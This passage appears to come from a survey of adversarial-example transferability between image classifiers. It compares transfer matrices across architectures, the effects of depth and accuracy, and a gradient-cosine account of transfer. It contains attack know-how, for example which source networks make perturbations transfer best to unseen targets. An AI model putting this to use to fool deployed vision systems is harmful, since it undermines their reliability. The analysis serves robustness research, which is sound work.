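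These groups are good evidence that architecture affects transfer even when the training recipe stays the same, except that Tang and colleagues trained transformers and MLP-Mixers with AdamW and convolutional networks with stochastic gradient descent. The choice of optimiser could partly explain why transformers differ from convolutional networks, but it cannot explain why lightweight convolutional networks differ from the common ones.

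Swin and ViTAE, two transformers that borrow features from convolutional networks, resisted adversarial images made on other families better than the other transformers did. Images made on these two also transferred better to every other family. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because the two designs combine properties of both architectures, but they did not test the idea.

The shared training recipe gave the transformers low clean accuracy. ViT-B/16 reached 66.7%, compared with 75.1% under a recipe designed for transformers, so the matrix may not describe the transformers that people download. The appendix also describes FGSM as a step towards the network's least likely class, which is not the usual version. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to check the released code to see which version produced the heatmaps.

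### Larger and pretrained networks

Liu, Dong and colleagues built ARES-Bench, a benchmark of 55 networks, for *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023). (A different group published the five-network tables in 2016.) ARES-Bench uses released weights for most of its standard networks, so each came with its own training recipe.

They split the networks into two matrices, one for the 36 networks without adversarial training (1,260 ordered pairs) and one for the 19 with it (342 pairs). The 36 include six ConvNeXts and nine networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million images. No cell pairs a standard network with an adversarially trained one, so these matrices cannot be used to test Awad and colleagues' finding about transfer between the two kinds.

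The main heatmaps use 20 steps of VMI-FGSM at a budget of 8/255. Liu and colleagues repeated them with four other attacks and reported that, across all five, ViTs were generally the hardest targets and ConvNeXts were the best sources.

Clean errors cannot explain why ViTs are hard targets. The three ViTs trained only on the standard ImageNet images have clean accuracies of 74.4% to 75.8%, compared with 83.2% to 84.3% for the three ConvNeXts trained on the same images. Counting clean errors as successful attacks would therefore make the gap in attack success look smaller.

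Liu and colleagues attribute the ConvNeXt result to a design that combines the gradients of convolutional networks with those of transformers. This fits Hwang and colleagues' finding that ConvNeXt-T clusters with transformers. But the ConvNeXts are also among the most accurate networks in the set and share several training techniques with Swin, so the effects of their design and training can't be separated in this matrix.

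The evidence on pretraining comes mostly from white-box attacks, and it conflicts. Liu and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21K made ViTs and ConvNeXts more robust to AutoAttack and Swins less robust. Tang and colleagues, counting an image as safe only if it survived every attack, found that pretraining on the same dataset made both a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 less robust. The two teams used different training recipes and robustness measures, and neither reports how pretraining changed the rate at which attacks transferred to a network.

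An earlier paper, *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021), measured transfer between all pairs of seven ImageNet networks, including Big Transfer models, which are ResNets designed for pretraining on large image sets. For each pair, it reports the highest transfer rate from three attacks. This is useful for estimating the worst case, but the rates for two pairs may come from different attacks, so a difference between them does not always reflect a difference between the networks.

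Liu and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks with higher white-box robustness generally also resisted transferred images better. ConvNeXts did best among the convolutional networks and Swins among the transformers. The table shows the white-box results by network size, as the percentage of images each network still classified correctly under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Family | Smallest (%) | Middle (%) | Largest (%) |
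|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 101, 152 | 34.1 | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| ConvNeXt-S, B, L | 54.3 | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| ViT-S, B | 43.7 | – | 49.7 |
| XCiT-S, M, L | 43.1 | 47.0 | 49.6 |
| Swin-S, B, L | 55.6 | 57.3 | 62.3 |

Accuracy under attack rises with size in every family. Clean accuracy rises with size too, which accounts for some of the increase. If the link between white-box and transfer robustness also holds within families, larger adversarially trained networks should be harder transfer targets. For networks without adversarial training, size made little difference to white-box robustness.

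### Newer studies that fill a few rows

Most recent papers introduce a new attack and use transfer tables to compare it with older ones, so they need many targets but few sources. The review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* by default generates adversarial images on ResNet-50, from 1,000 photographs with a perturbation budget of 16/255. It tests them on seven other standard networks and five defences. This gives one row of a transfer matrix, with no ConvNeXt and no two standard networks of different sizes from the same family.

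*NAT* (2025) tests many more targets. It attacks individual neurons inside VGG-16 and tests the images on 41 networks: 16 convolutional, 7 transformers and 18 hybrids. Across 20 of the attacked neurons, the average transfer rate was 80.8% to ResNet-152, 65.5% to ConvNeXt and 24.8% to Swin. Swin had the lowest rate of the three for every neuron, and ConvNeXt had a lower rate than ResNet-152 for 19 of the 20. But the neurons were chosen for how well their attacks transferred to DenseNet-121, a convolutional network. This may favour attacks that work on other convolutional networks, so the gap to Swin could be smaller with a different choice of neurons.

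*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) compares 20 attacks. The standard ConvNeXt-L was easier to fool than ViT-S and Swin-S under all 20. The attack that did best against the two transformers had a success rate of 92.0% on ConvNeXt-L, 59.4% on ViT-S and 37.4% on Swin-S. ConvNeXt-L is also much larger than either transformer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

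*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) uses several source models at once to make each adversarial image, then tests it on 9 transformers, 8 convolutional networks and 6 hybrids. The paper's own attack had an average transfer rate of 46.7% on the transformers and 51.0% on the convolutional networks. Rates varied much more within each type, from 21.8% for Swin-B to more than 60% for DeiT-B among the transformers, and from 26.4% for ResNet-152 to 64.4% for VGG-16 among the convolutional networks.

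One of the convolutional targets, a ResNet-50 from the Big Transfer series, was easier to fool than the ordinary ResNet-50 under all seven attacks in the table, with an average rate of 37.1% compared with 31.3%. This is only weak evidence that pretraining makes a network easier to fool, because Big Transfer models also use different normalisation layers.

### Small and large members of one family

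The table gives transfer rates from the three of these studies that include networks of different sizes from the same family. The rates for standard networks are averages over the seven attacks in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*. For defended ConvNeXts, Djilani and colleagues ran ten attacks in three settings each, and the table gives the average for the setting with the highest rates. The figures from *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* are for the attack that did best against standard transformers.

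| Targets (smaller, larger) | Training | Study | Smaller (%) | Larger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ResNet-152 | Standard | *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* | 31.3 | 17.5 |
| DenseNet-169, DenseNet-201 | Standard | Same | 43.0 | 40.2 |
| VGG-16, VGG-19 | Standard | Same | 47.3 | 44.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B, ConvNeXt-L | Defended | Djilani and colleagues | 5.1 | 5.3 |
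| ConvNeXt-B, ConvNeXt-L | Adversarial | *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* | 9.7 | 8.2 |
| Swin-B, Swin-L | Adversarial | Same | 7.0 | 8.9 |

The VGG-19 average uses 38.9% for one attack, because the printed 28.9% does not match the average given for that row.

In each pair of standard networks, the deeper one was harder to fool under every attack. The gap was largest for ResNet, where ResNet-152 was fooled only 53% to 57% as often as ResNet-50. In torchvision's original weights, the two differ by only 2.2 points in clean accuracy, so clean errors would explain little of the gap. Different training recipes could explain more, if the two ResNets came from different releases. The gaps for DenseNet and VGG are small, and the seven attacks are not independent tests because they share the same targets.

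Network size made no consistent difference to transfer among defended networks. All the rates were below 10%, so a difference of one or two points between sizes could come from the choice of images or attack.

### How the ranking changes with the source

*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025) uses eight networks as both sources and targets. Before classification, the images pass through NRP, a defence that tries to remove the perturbation. The table shows transfer rates from two of the networks to the other six for DIM, an iterated attack that randomly resizes the image at each step.

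| Target | From ResNet-18 (%) | Rank | From ViT-B (%) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 64.5 | 1 | 47.9 | 1 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 40.7 | 2 | 34.1 | 6 |
| ResNet-101 | 39.5 | 3 | 34.3 | 5 |
| Swin-T | 34.7 | 4 | 39.0 | 2 |
| Visformer-S | 30.4 | 5 | 35.4 | 3 |
| PiT-B | 25.8 | 6 | 34.4 | 4 |

ResNet-101 is an easier target than Swin-T by 4.8 points when the source is ResNet-18, but Swin-T is easier by 4.7 points when the source is ViT-B. The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.09. Some of the changes in order are probably noise, because a rate near 35% has a standard error of 1.5 points with 1,000 images, and the last four targets in the ViT-B column are within 1.3 points of one another. DenseNet-121 is the easiest target from both sources, so part of a ranking can stay the same when the source changes.

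The ranking of targets can also change between two convolutional sources. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) tests eight defended targets with images made on four sources at a perturbation budget of 16/255. With the BIA attack, images made on VGG-19 fooled a defended ResNet-18 more often than a defended ViT-B (12.1% versus 8.9%), but images made on DenseNet-169 fooled the ViT-B more often (19.0% versus 14.1%).

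An architecture's name is not enough to identify a target. In the same table, Swin-B was the easiest of the eight targets to attack in 11 of 12 rows, but Liu and colleagues found that their adversarially trained Swins were the most resistant transformers. The two studies probably used differently trained versions.

A single row can therefore rank targets for one source, one attack and one budget. The comparison is fair because every target is tested on the same images, as long as clean errors do not count. The row's average is less useful because, without other rows, a high average could mean either a good source or easy targets. Averaging a few rows helps only if the sources are varied. In the example above, ResNet-101 and Swin-T have almost the same average over the two sources, but with three sources like ResNet-18 and one like ViT-B, ResNet-101 would look 2.4 points easier to attack than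 Swin-T.

A few rows also aren't enough to tell whether transfer is lopsided, because that requires the rates in both directions between two models. *NAT* gives the rate from VGG-16 to ConvNeXt but not the reverse, and Wu and colleagues' matrix showed that the two can differ greatly.

Attacks from a few sources also can't show which targets belong together. In the VGG-16 row, ConvNeXt's result is closer to ResNet-152's than to Swin's, although Hwang and colleagues placed ConvNeXt-T in the same cluster as Swin-T. Both results can be true because the row measures how each network responds to images made on VGG-16, not how often the networks fool each other.

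Robustness rankings can also change with the attack and the budget. In Tang and colleagues' white-box tests, ViT was more robust than ResNet under AutoAttack but less robust under FGSM. DeiT was more robust than ResNeXt under PGD at 0.5/255 but less robust at 2/255. Liu and colleagues say differences in budget explain earlier disagreements over whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. They plot white-box accuracy across a range of budgets, but their transfer heatmaps use only 8/255.

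## Which networks are easier targets and which are better sources

A ranking of targets based on a few rows of a matrix applies only to the sources in those rows. A full matrix can separate a network's role as a source from its role as a target, but few of the studies set out to test whether size (number of parameters), depth (number of layers) or accuracy affects either one. The table lists what each study implies about these three properties, for sources and for targets. The last column shows whether the transfer rates exclude images that the target misclassifies without any attack.

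The last row is from a newer study, *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Block Stretch and Shrink* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which compared methods for making adversarial images transfer better.

| Study | Sources | Targets | Clean errors excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rozsa and colleagues | Deep ResNets best, but with larger perturbations | No clear trend | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues, 2016 | No clear trend | The three ResNets, the most accurate, hardest | Yes |
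| Su and colleagues | VGGs best, though larger and less accurate than most | Not compared by size or accuracy | Only the source's errors |
| Wu and colleagues | Accurate networks with few parameters best | Deeper members of a family harder | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues | Swin and ViTAE transfer best to other families | Swin and ViTAE resist other families best | Probably |
| Hwang and colleagues | Scores average both directions | Scores average both directions | Yes |
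| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | ConvNeXts best, and among the most accurate | ViTs hardest, though less accurate than ConvNeXts | Unclear |
| Klause and Bunzel | Doubtful measure of success | Doubtful measure of success | Unclear |
| Awad and colleagues | Ranking changes with adversarial training | Not compared by size | No |
| *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* | Several sources at once | Deeper ResNet, DenseNet and VGG harder | Unclear |
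| Liu, Ye and colleagues | ResNet-18 or ResNet-101 better, depending on target and attack | ResNet-18 easier than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 | Unclear |

### Accuracy and capacity of the source

Wu and colleagues tested the source's properties most directly, looking at its architecture, test accuracy and capacity, measured by the number of parameters. Their six-network matrix covers architecture. For the other two properties, they attacked a single target, VGG-19 with batch normalisation, from a range of torchvision networks. They left out VGG-style sources so that none would benefit from resembling the target. They ran FGSM and 20 steps of I-FGSM, both at a budget of 15/255.

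They plotted each source by its clean error and parameter count, and labelled it with its transfer rate. The best sources had low error and few parameters. Sources with high error or many parameters transferred much less well. They reported the same pattern for other targets.

The researchers expected the result for accuracy because accurate networks all approximate the true boundaries between classes. These networks' boundaries should therefore be similar, while an inaccurate network's will differ. The result for capacity puzzled the researchers. They advised against using deep networks as sources but said they could not fully explain why.

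The plot doesn't show whether capacity or design makes some networks better sources, because torchvision's accurate networks with few parameters were mostly DenseNets at the time. DenseNet-121, for instance, has less than a fifth as many parameters as ResNet-101 and is only 3 percentage points less accurate. DenseNets may be good sources for some reason other than their capacity, such as the dense connections between their layers.

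Accuracy also explains little of the difference among the better networks. ResNet-18 is 7.6 points less accurate than ResNet-101, yet in the six-network matrix, adversarial images made on it fooled the two VGGs about 12 to 16 points more often.

Wu and colleagues then varied depth on smaller datasets. On MNIST they trained fully connected networks with 0, 2, 4 and 8 hidden layers of 500 units each and attacked them with FGSM at a budget of 40/255.

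| Source ↓ / Target → | 0 layers | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 layers | – | 62.9 | 62.9 | 64.4 | 63.4 |
| 2 layers | 52.9 | – | 48.3 | 49.4 | 50.2 |
| 4 layers | 47.3 | 43.1 | – | 44.8 | 45.1 |
| 8 layers | 31.2 | 29.2 | 29.0 | – | 29.8 |

The row means fall steadily with depth, so deeper networks were worse sources. They were not clearly easier targets. When two targets are compared on the two sources they share, their average rates differ by at most 3.4 points and show no trend with depth. The column means rise from 43.8% for no hidden layers to 52.9% for eight because the diagonal is empty, so each column leaves out its own network, and the eight-layer network is the weakest source.

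Wu and colleagues said that all the networks in this MNIST experiment classified every training image and more than 98% of test images correctly. A network with no hidden layers is a linear classifier, which normally cannot do that on MNIST. The network in the top row, which is the best source, may therefore be less accurate than the others.

On CIFAR-10 the effect of depth was less regular. Images made on ResNet-20, ResNet-44 and ResNet-56 fooled a DenseNet 71.6%, 65.8% and 40.3% of the time, respectively. But images made on ResNet-56 fooled ResNet-20 slightly more often than those made on ResNet-44 (66.2% versus 65.4%), which Wu and colleagues acknowledged as a counter-example.

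The clearest evidence about accuracy is also from CIFAR-10. LeNet, a much older design, had a clean accuracy of 76.9%, compared with 92.4% for ResNet-20 and 94.2% for the DenseNet. FGSM images made on LeNet fooled the other two about 29% of the time, while images made on either of those two fooled the other about 72% of the time. LeNet was also a hard target, fooled by only 25% to 26% of the images made on the other two. If those rates include LeNet's clean errors, which are 23.1% of test images, the attacks had almost no effect on it.

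### Depth within a family, for both roles

Wu and colleagues discussed depth only for sources, but their ImageNet tables also include the matching figures for targets. The table below compares the shallower and deeper member of each family, leaving out transfer within families, where rates are high. The first three rows average over four other networks and use five steps of I-FGSM, while the last two average over three and use 100 steps. Rates are percentages and exclude clean errors.

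| Pair (shallower, deeper) | Source: shallower | Source: deeper | Target: shallower | Target: deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ResNet-101 | 48.7 | 42.9 | 43.3 | 31.8 |
| DenseNet-121, DenseNet-161 | 57.8 | 55.7 | 32.2 | 26.0 |
| VGG-13, VGG-16 | 16.3 | 16.8 | 53.6 | 51.4 |
| ResNet-34, ResNet-152 | 51.5 | 47.7 | 37.5 | 27.0 |
| VGG-13, VGG-19 | 21.2 | 23.8 | 54.6 | 49.5 |

The deeper network is the harder target in all five pairs. It is the worse source in the ResNet and DenseNet pairs but the better source in both VGG pairs.

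Wu and colleagues also ran a second attack on each set of networks. For the first set it was FGSM, and for the second it was a version of I-FGSM that smooths the source's gradient. Counting every partner network under both attacks gives 36 comparisons for each role. The shallower network was the easier target in 34 of them and the better source in 18, or half. Both exceptions for targets are VGG pairs under the smoothed attack. The comparisons share images and networks, so they are much weaker evidence than 36 separate experiments, but they show that depth affects targets more consistently than sources. Wu and colleagues' own conclusion about depth concerned sources.

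DenseNet-161 is both wider and deeper than DenseNet-121, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of depth. In every family, the deeper network usually also has higher clean accuracy.

### ResNet-18 against ResNet-101 under newer attacks

Liu, Ye and colleagues more recently compared the same two ResNets as sources. Their attack cuts the image into blocks, stretches some and shrinks others, and averages the source's gradient over many altered copies. The first version of the paper, from November 2025, used ResNet-18 as a source but not ResNet-101. A July 2026 revision, with a new title, added ResNet-101. It also added copies that look tilted to the attack, which is now called FRO.

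The experiments used 1,000 images, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps with momentum. At each step the attacks averaged the gradient over 21 altered copies. The next table compares the two sources on the ten targets they share, using FRO and five competing attacks. Five targets are convolutional (ResNet-50, ResNeXt-50, DenseNet-121, Inception-v3 and Inception-v4), and five are transformers or close relatives (ViT, PiT, Visformer, Swin and CaiT). Averages are in percent.

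| Attack | Convolutional targets: ResNet-18 source | Convolutional targets: ResNet-101 source | Transformer targets: ResNet-18 source | Transformer targets: ResNet-101 source | Targets where ResNet-18 leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRO | 96.5 | 91.9 | 80.9 | 81.5 | 7 of 10 |
| CWT | 95.7 | 89.5 | 74.0 | 77.4 | 6 of 10 |
| SIA | 93.2 | 86.1 | 63.8 | 68.9 | 6 of 10 |
| OPS | 92.6 | 90.8 | 68.5 | 80.4 | 3 of 10 |
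| SID | 91.6 | 90.7 | 62.8 | 81.1 | 3 of 10 |
| DeCoWA | 90.1 | 90.1 | 65.9 | 74.5 | 3 of 10 |

With the FRO attack, ResNet-18 is a better source than ResNet-101 on seven targets, by 2.6 to 6.1 percentage points. For example, images made on ResNet-18 fooled Inception-v3 96.3% of the time, compared with 90.2% for images made on ResNet-101. Across all six attacks, though, ResNet-18 leads in only 28 of 60 comparisons.

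Whether ResNet-18 or ResNet-101 was the better source depended mostly on the type of target. Under every attack, ResNet-18 was better against DenseNet-121 and both Inception networks, and ResNet-101 was better against ViT, PiT and CaiT. The largest gap was against ViT with SID, where images made on ResNet-101 succeeded 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.4% for images made on ResNet-18. An average over targets would therefore favour ResNet-18 if most of them were convolutional and ResNet-101 if most were transformers.

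In the same tables from the November 2025 version, five attacks from Inception-v3 fooled ResNet-18 90.3% of the time on average and ResNet-101 75.4%. The same attacks from DenseNet-121 fooled them 98.3% and 89.9% of the time. ResNet-18 was the easier target in all ten comparisons. The paper does not mention excluding images that the networks misclassified without an attack, so those errors might have raised ResNet-18's rates. But if every image counted and both networks had torchvision's published accuracies, ResNet-18 would still be easier to fool in all ten comparisons after subtracting those errors.

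The revision replaces ResNet-101 with ResNet-50 among the targets. ResNet-18 was easier to fool than ResNet-50 in 22 of 24 comparisons (six attacks from each of four sources). In both exceptions the source was ResNet-101, the only ResNet among the four.

### The first-order account

A formula in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018; presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2019) helps explain why networks behave so differently as targets and as sources. It applies to a small perturbation of fixed Euclidean length ε, rather than one with the usual limit on each pixel.

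Let ℓ be the target's loss on an image x, and let g be its gradient with respect to the pixels. Let ĝ be the gradient of the source's loss. The attacker sees only ĝ, and the best small step for raising the source's loss is to move a distance ε along it:

δ = ε · ĝ / ‖ĝ‖

For a small step, the target's loss changes by roughly the dot product of the step and the target's gradient:

ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) ≈ δ · g = ε · (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖

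Multiplying and dividing by ‖g‖ turns the fraction into a cosine:

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε · cos(ĝ, g) · ‖g‖

The size of the target's gradient, ‖g‖, is the same whichever source the attacker uses, while the cosine between the source's and target's gradients depends on both networks. The size of the source's gradient cancels out, so a steep loss doesn't make a network a better source. On this account, a good source is one whose gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradients of many targets.

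In a white-box attack the two gradients are identical, so the cosine is 1 and the rise is ε · ‖g‖. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box rise that a transferred attack achieves.

An example with three invented networks shows how the factors combine. The perturbation has length ε = 10 with pixel values from 0 to 1, close to the length of an FGSM perturbation at 8/255 (about 12). Network A has a gradient of size 30, while B and C each have a gradient of size 15. The cosines between the gradients are 0.02 for A and B, 0.01 for A and C, and 0.04 for B and C, which span the range of averages that Liu and colleagues measured in 2016. The table gives the rise in each target's loss.

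| Source ↓ / Target → | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 10 × 0.02 × 15 = 3.0 | 10 × 0.01 × 15 = 1.5 |
| B | 10 × 0.02 × 30 = 6.0 | – | 10 × 0.04 × 15 = 6.0 |
| C | 10 × 0.01 × 30 = 3.0 | 10 × 0.04 × 15 = 6.0 | – |

Suppose the loss is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score, and the correct class starts 4 points ahead on all three networks. The label then changes if the loss rises by more than 4. Images made on B fool both A and C, images made on C fool B, and images made on A fool neither B nor C. A is a poor source and an easy target, much like the VGGs in Wu and colleagues' matrix.

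The example also answers Wu and colleagues' objection that similarity alone cannot explain lopsided transfer. The cosine is the same in both directions, but the rise is twice as large from B to A because the target, A, has a gradient twice as large as B's. Similarity can therefore explain part of the transfer, while the size of the target's gradient makes it lopsided.

The symmetry of the cosine also makes the formula testable. If the formula holds exactly on an image, multiplying the rises in loss around any loop of three networks gives the same number in both directions. In the example, A to B to C and back to A gives 3 × 6 × 3 = 54, and the reverse gives 1.5 × 6 × 6 = 54. Transfer rates are not enough for this test because they record only whether the label changed, so the matrices would need to include the loss on each adversarial image.

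Gradient size alone does not measure vulnerability. Multiplying all of A's scores by ten would raise its gradient to 300 and its lead to 40 without changing any prediction. Vulnerability depends on the ratio of the lead to the gradient size, which is the distance d in the earlier calculation from Liu's cosines. Demontis and colleagues warned against comparing gradient sizes between models that use different learning algorithms. In their tests, a lightly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the easiest to fool.

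### Tests of the formula

Demontis and colleagues attacked classifiers that told handwritten 8s from 9s and others that detected malicious Android apps, not ImageNet networks. They trained a simple and a complex version with each learning algorithm, which differed mainly in regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's function smooth. They repeated the digit experiment on ten random splits of the data.

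The complex versions had larger gradients and were easier targets, while the simple versions were better sources on average. Both differences were statistically significant at the 5% level for every algorithm attacked. Attacks also kept more of their white-box effect after transfer between pairs with a higher cosine similarity.

The two neural networks in the digit experiment had the same two hidden layers and differed only in weight decay, a form of regularisation. The results therefore concern complexity in the sense of how smooth a network's function is. They give no information about depth, so they do not contradict the finding that deeper ImageNet networks are harder targets.

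Wu and colleagues' smoothed attack is a better test of the cosine on ImageNet. At each step, it makes 20 copies of the image with random noise added and averages the source's gradients on them. For two pairs of networks, they found that the cosine between this averaged gradient and the target's gradient increased as they averaged over more copies. The target's gradient does not depend on how the attacker computes the perturbation, so only the pair's factor changed.

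The attack transferred better than ordinary I-FGSM in all 20 cells of a five-network matrix, raising the average rate from 47.4% to 71.6%. Both attacks computed 100 gradients per image, but they used different step sizes (five steps of 5 levels, against 100 steps of 1 for I-FGSM), so better alignment may not account for the whole gain.

Smoothing also improved deep sources relative to shallow ones. With the ordinary attack, ResNet-34 beat ResNet-152 by about 6 points against both VGGs. With the smoothed attack, its lead shrank to 3.7 and 1.9 points, while ResNet-152's lead against DenseNet-121 grew from 1.0 to 4.9 points. Some of the disadvantage of deep sources may come from noise in their gradients, which an attacker can average away. This could also be why ResNet-101 does well as a source in the newer attacks, all of which average over altered copies.

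### Where the formula fails

The formula uses the target's gradient at the original image. As the image moves, that gradient changes, and the simplest correction adds a term for curvature:

rise ≈ ε · cos(ĝ, g) · ‖g‖ + ½ · ε² · κ

Here κ is the curvature of the target's loss along the perturbation. The first term grows in proportion to ε and the second in proportion to ε², so the second is larger once the perturbation is big enough. The two are equal when ε = 2 · cos(ĝ, g) · ‖g‖ / κ, so with a cosine of 0.03 the second term overtakes the first at 3% of the perturbation size needed with perfect alignment. In the invented example, a curvature of magnitude 0.12 would double the rise from B to A or cancel it, depending on its sign. The same curvature would hardly matter to a white-box attack on A, whose first term is 300. Demontis and colleagues noted that the approximation can still hold for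 larger perturbations if the classifier is close to linear.

Transfer rates also depend on the number of attack steps, which the cosine at the original image does not capture. After the first step the attacker computes a new gradient at a new image, so the final perturbation no longer lies along ĝ. In Wu and colleagues' matrix, five steps transferred better than one from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-18 (63.8% against 49.3%) and worse from VGG-13 to ResNet-18 (26.8% against 35.5%). Demontis and colleagues handled this with a third measure, the variance of the source's loss across different training sets. If the loss varies a lot, a long attack may end at a loss peak that exists only in that source.

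The formula also implies that a transferred attack cannot beat a white-box attack of the same length, since a cosine cannot exceed 1. Demontis and colleagues found exceptions in attacks that tamper with training data, and they cited similar cases for adversarial inputs. They suggested that following the gradient of a smoother source can lead the attacker to a better point on the target's loss than following the target's own gradient.

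Random forests, which classify with many decision trees, are an extreme case. Their output changes in jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the formula predicts no effect. But small perturbations made on other models fooled forests trained to classify digits. One tree checked whether a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

Under the pixel budgets in most ImageNet matrices, the best small step follows the sign of ĝ instead of ĝ itself. The target's factor is then the sum of the absolute values of g, and the pair's factor is no longer symmetric. For example, if the first network has gradient ĝ = (1, 0.1) over two pixels and the second has g = (1, −1), an attack from the first to the second has no first-order effect because the two changes cancel. The reverse attack keeps 82% of the white-box effect on the first network. The pair's factor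 can therefore also contribute to differences between the two directions.

### Counting networks instead of cells

The sample size for a trend across targets is the number of targets, however many cells the matrix has. If a matrix of 18 networks shows a correlation of 0.4 between a target's accuracy and its column mean, that correlation is computed from only 18 points, even though the matrix has 306 off-diagonal cells.

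The standard test for a correlation r across n independent points uses

t = r · √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With r = 0.4 and n = 18, t is 1.75 (p ≈ 0.10), below the 2.12 needed for significance at the 5% level. With the same r and n = 306, t would be 7.6 and the result would look highly significant.

Plotting all 306 cells against the target's accuracy will usually give a correlation below 0.4, because rates also vary within each column. If differences between targets account for a quarter of the variance among cells, the correlation falls to 0.4 × √0.25 = 0.2. That is still well above the significance threshold for 306 points, so the correlation would still be wrongly judged significant.

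The table gives the smallest correlation that is significant at the 5% level, first counting each cell as a separate point and then counting each network as one point.

| Networks | Off-diagonal cells | Threshold counting cells | Threshold counting networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 18 | 306 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| 36 | 1,260 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 69 | 4,692 | 0.03 | 0.24 |

Cells in the same column are not independent, because they share a target. If NASNet is unusually easy to fool for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, all 17 cells in its column will be high. Testing more images or more sources makes each column mean more precise, but it adds no new targets. The same applies to rows in comparisons of sources.

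In Wu and colleagues' six-network matrix, the correlation between a target's published torchvision accuracy and its column mean is about −0.68, so the more accurate networks tended to be harder targets. This could be chance, because with six networks a correlation must reach about 0.81 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level.

The effective sample size may be smaller than 18, because Su and colleagues' networks belong to seven families and members of a family behave alike. If each family counted as one point, the threshold for a significant correlation would be 0.75. A study would need about 47 independent networks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4, and none of the full matrices has that many families.

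A permutation test avoids the mistake without any formula. It keeps the matrix fixed, shuffles the accuracies among the networks many times, and counts how often a shuffled correlation is as strong as the real one. For a property of pairs, such as the cosine between gradients, the test should shuffle whole networks, moving each network's row and column together.

### Accuracy, year and family

Even a significant correlation would not show that accuracy is the cause, because more accurate networks also tend to be newer and to come from different families than less accurate ones. Su and colleagues list the year of each of their networks, from AlexNet in 2012 (56.9% accuracy, 8 layers) through the VGGs in 2014 (about 71%, 16 and 19 layers) to the ResNet-v2 networks in 2016 (76% to 78%, 50 to 152 layers). Without the three MobileNets, which are deliberately small, the correlation between year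 and accuracy is 0.85.

With that much overlap, the effect of accuracy is hard to distinguish from the effects of other changes over those years, such as skip connections, batch normalisation, larger input images or new training methods. Parameter count does not follow the same trend, since the VGGs have far more parameters than DenseNet-161, which is newer and more accurate. Depth is easy to misread in Su and colleagues' table, where the layers column lists 128, 160 and 224 for the three MobileNets. Those numbers are the widths of their input images.

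Comparing networks within one family removes much of this confounding. ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 share a basic design, date from the same period and, in torchvision's original weights, take images of the same size. A gap between them is therefore more likely to come from depth than a gap between ResNet-101 and AlexNet is. They still differ in accuracy and parameter count, so the comparison shows that something linked to depth matters without identifying it. One pair is also only one observation, and the result needs to repeat in other families.

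### Which claims survive

The best-supported claim about targets is that deeper members of a convolutional family are harder to fool than shallower ones when both have had standard training. This holds for ResNets, DenseNets and VGGs in Wu and colleagues' tables, which exclude clean errors, and in the 2025 ensemble study. Liu, Ye and colleagues' results show the same for ResNets under several newer attacks. The effect is large for ResNets but only a few points for VGGs. Su and colleagues' white-box results also suggest that deeper networks are harder to fool.

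The evidence comes from only three families, and if depth had no effect, all three would show a trend in the same direction by chance one time in four. For defended networks, size made no consistent difference to transfer. None of the comparisons is between small and large versions of a standard transformer.

The evidence does not support the claim that accurate networks are easier targets. Within families, the more accurate network is usually the harder target. Across families, the claim rests mainly on Su and colleagues' accuracy–distortion law, which describes white-box attacks, and on Klause and Bunzel's ranking, which depends on a doubtful measure of success. Parameter count does not predict difficulty across families either. The VGGs have the most parameters in Wu and colleagues' matrix and are the easiest targets, while ResNet-101 has four times as many as ResNet-18 and is harder to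 fool.

Small or shallow networks are better sources only in some conditions. Among ResNets, they are better when the targets are convolutional and the attack is plain FGSM or I-FGSM. They are not better among VGGs with batch normalisation, or among ResNets when the target is a plain transformer and the attack averages over altered copies.

A source network's accuracy matters mainly when it is low. AlexNet on ImageNet and LeNet on CIFAR-10 were much less accurate than the other networks around them, and adversarial images made on them rarely transferred. Among networks with more than about 70% accuracy, no study has shown a trend with accuracy that is separate from network family. The ConvNeXts' success as sources, for example, could come from their shared design. An attacker choosing between ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 would do better to consider whether the target is a convolutional network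 or a transformer than to compare the two ResNets' size or accuracy.
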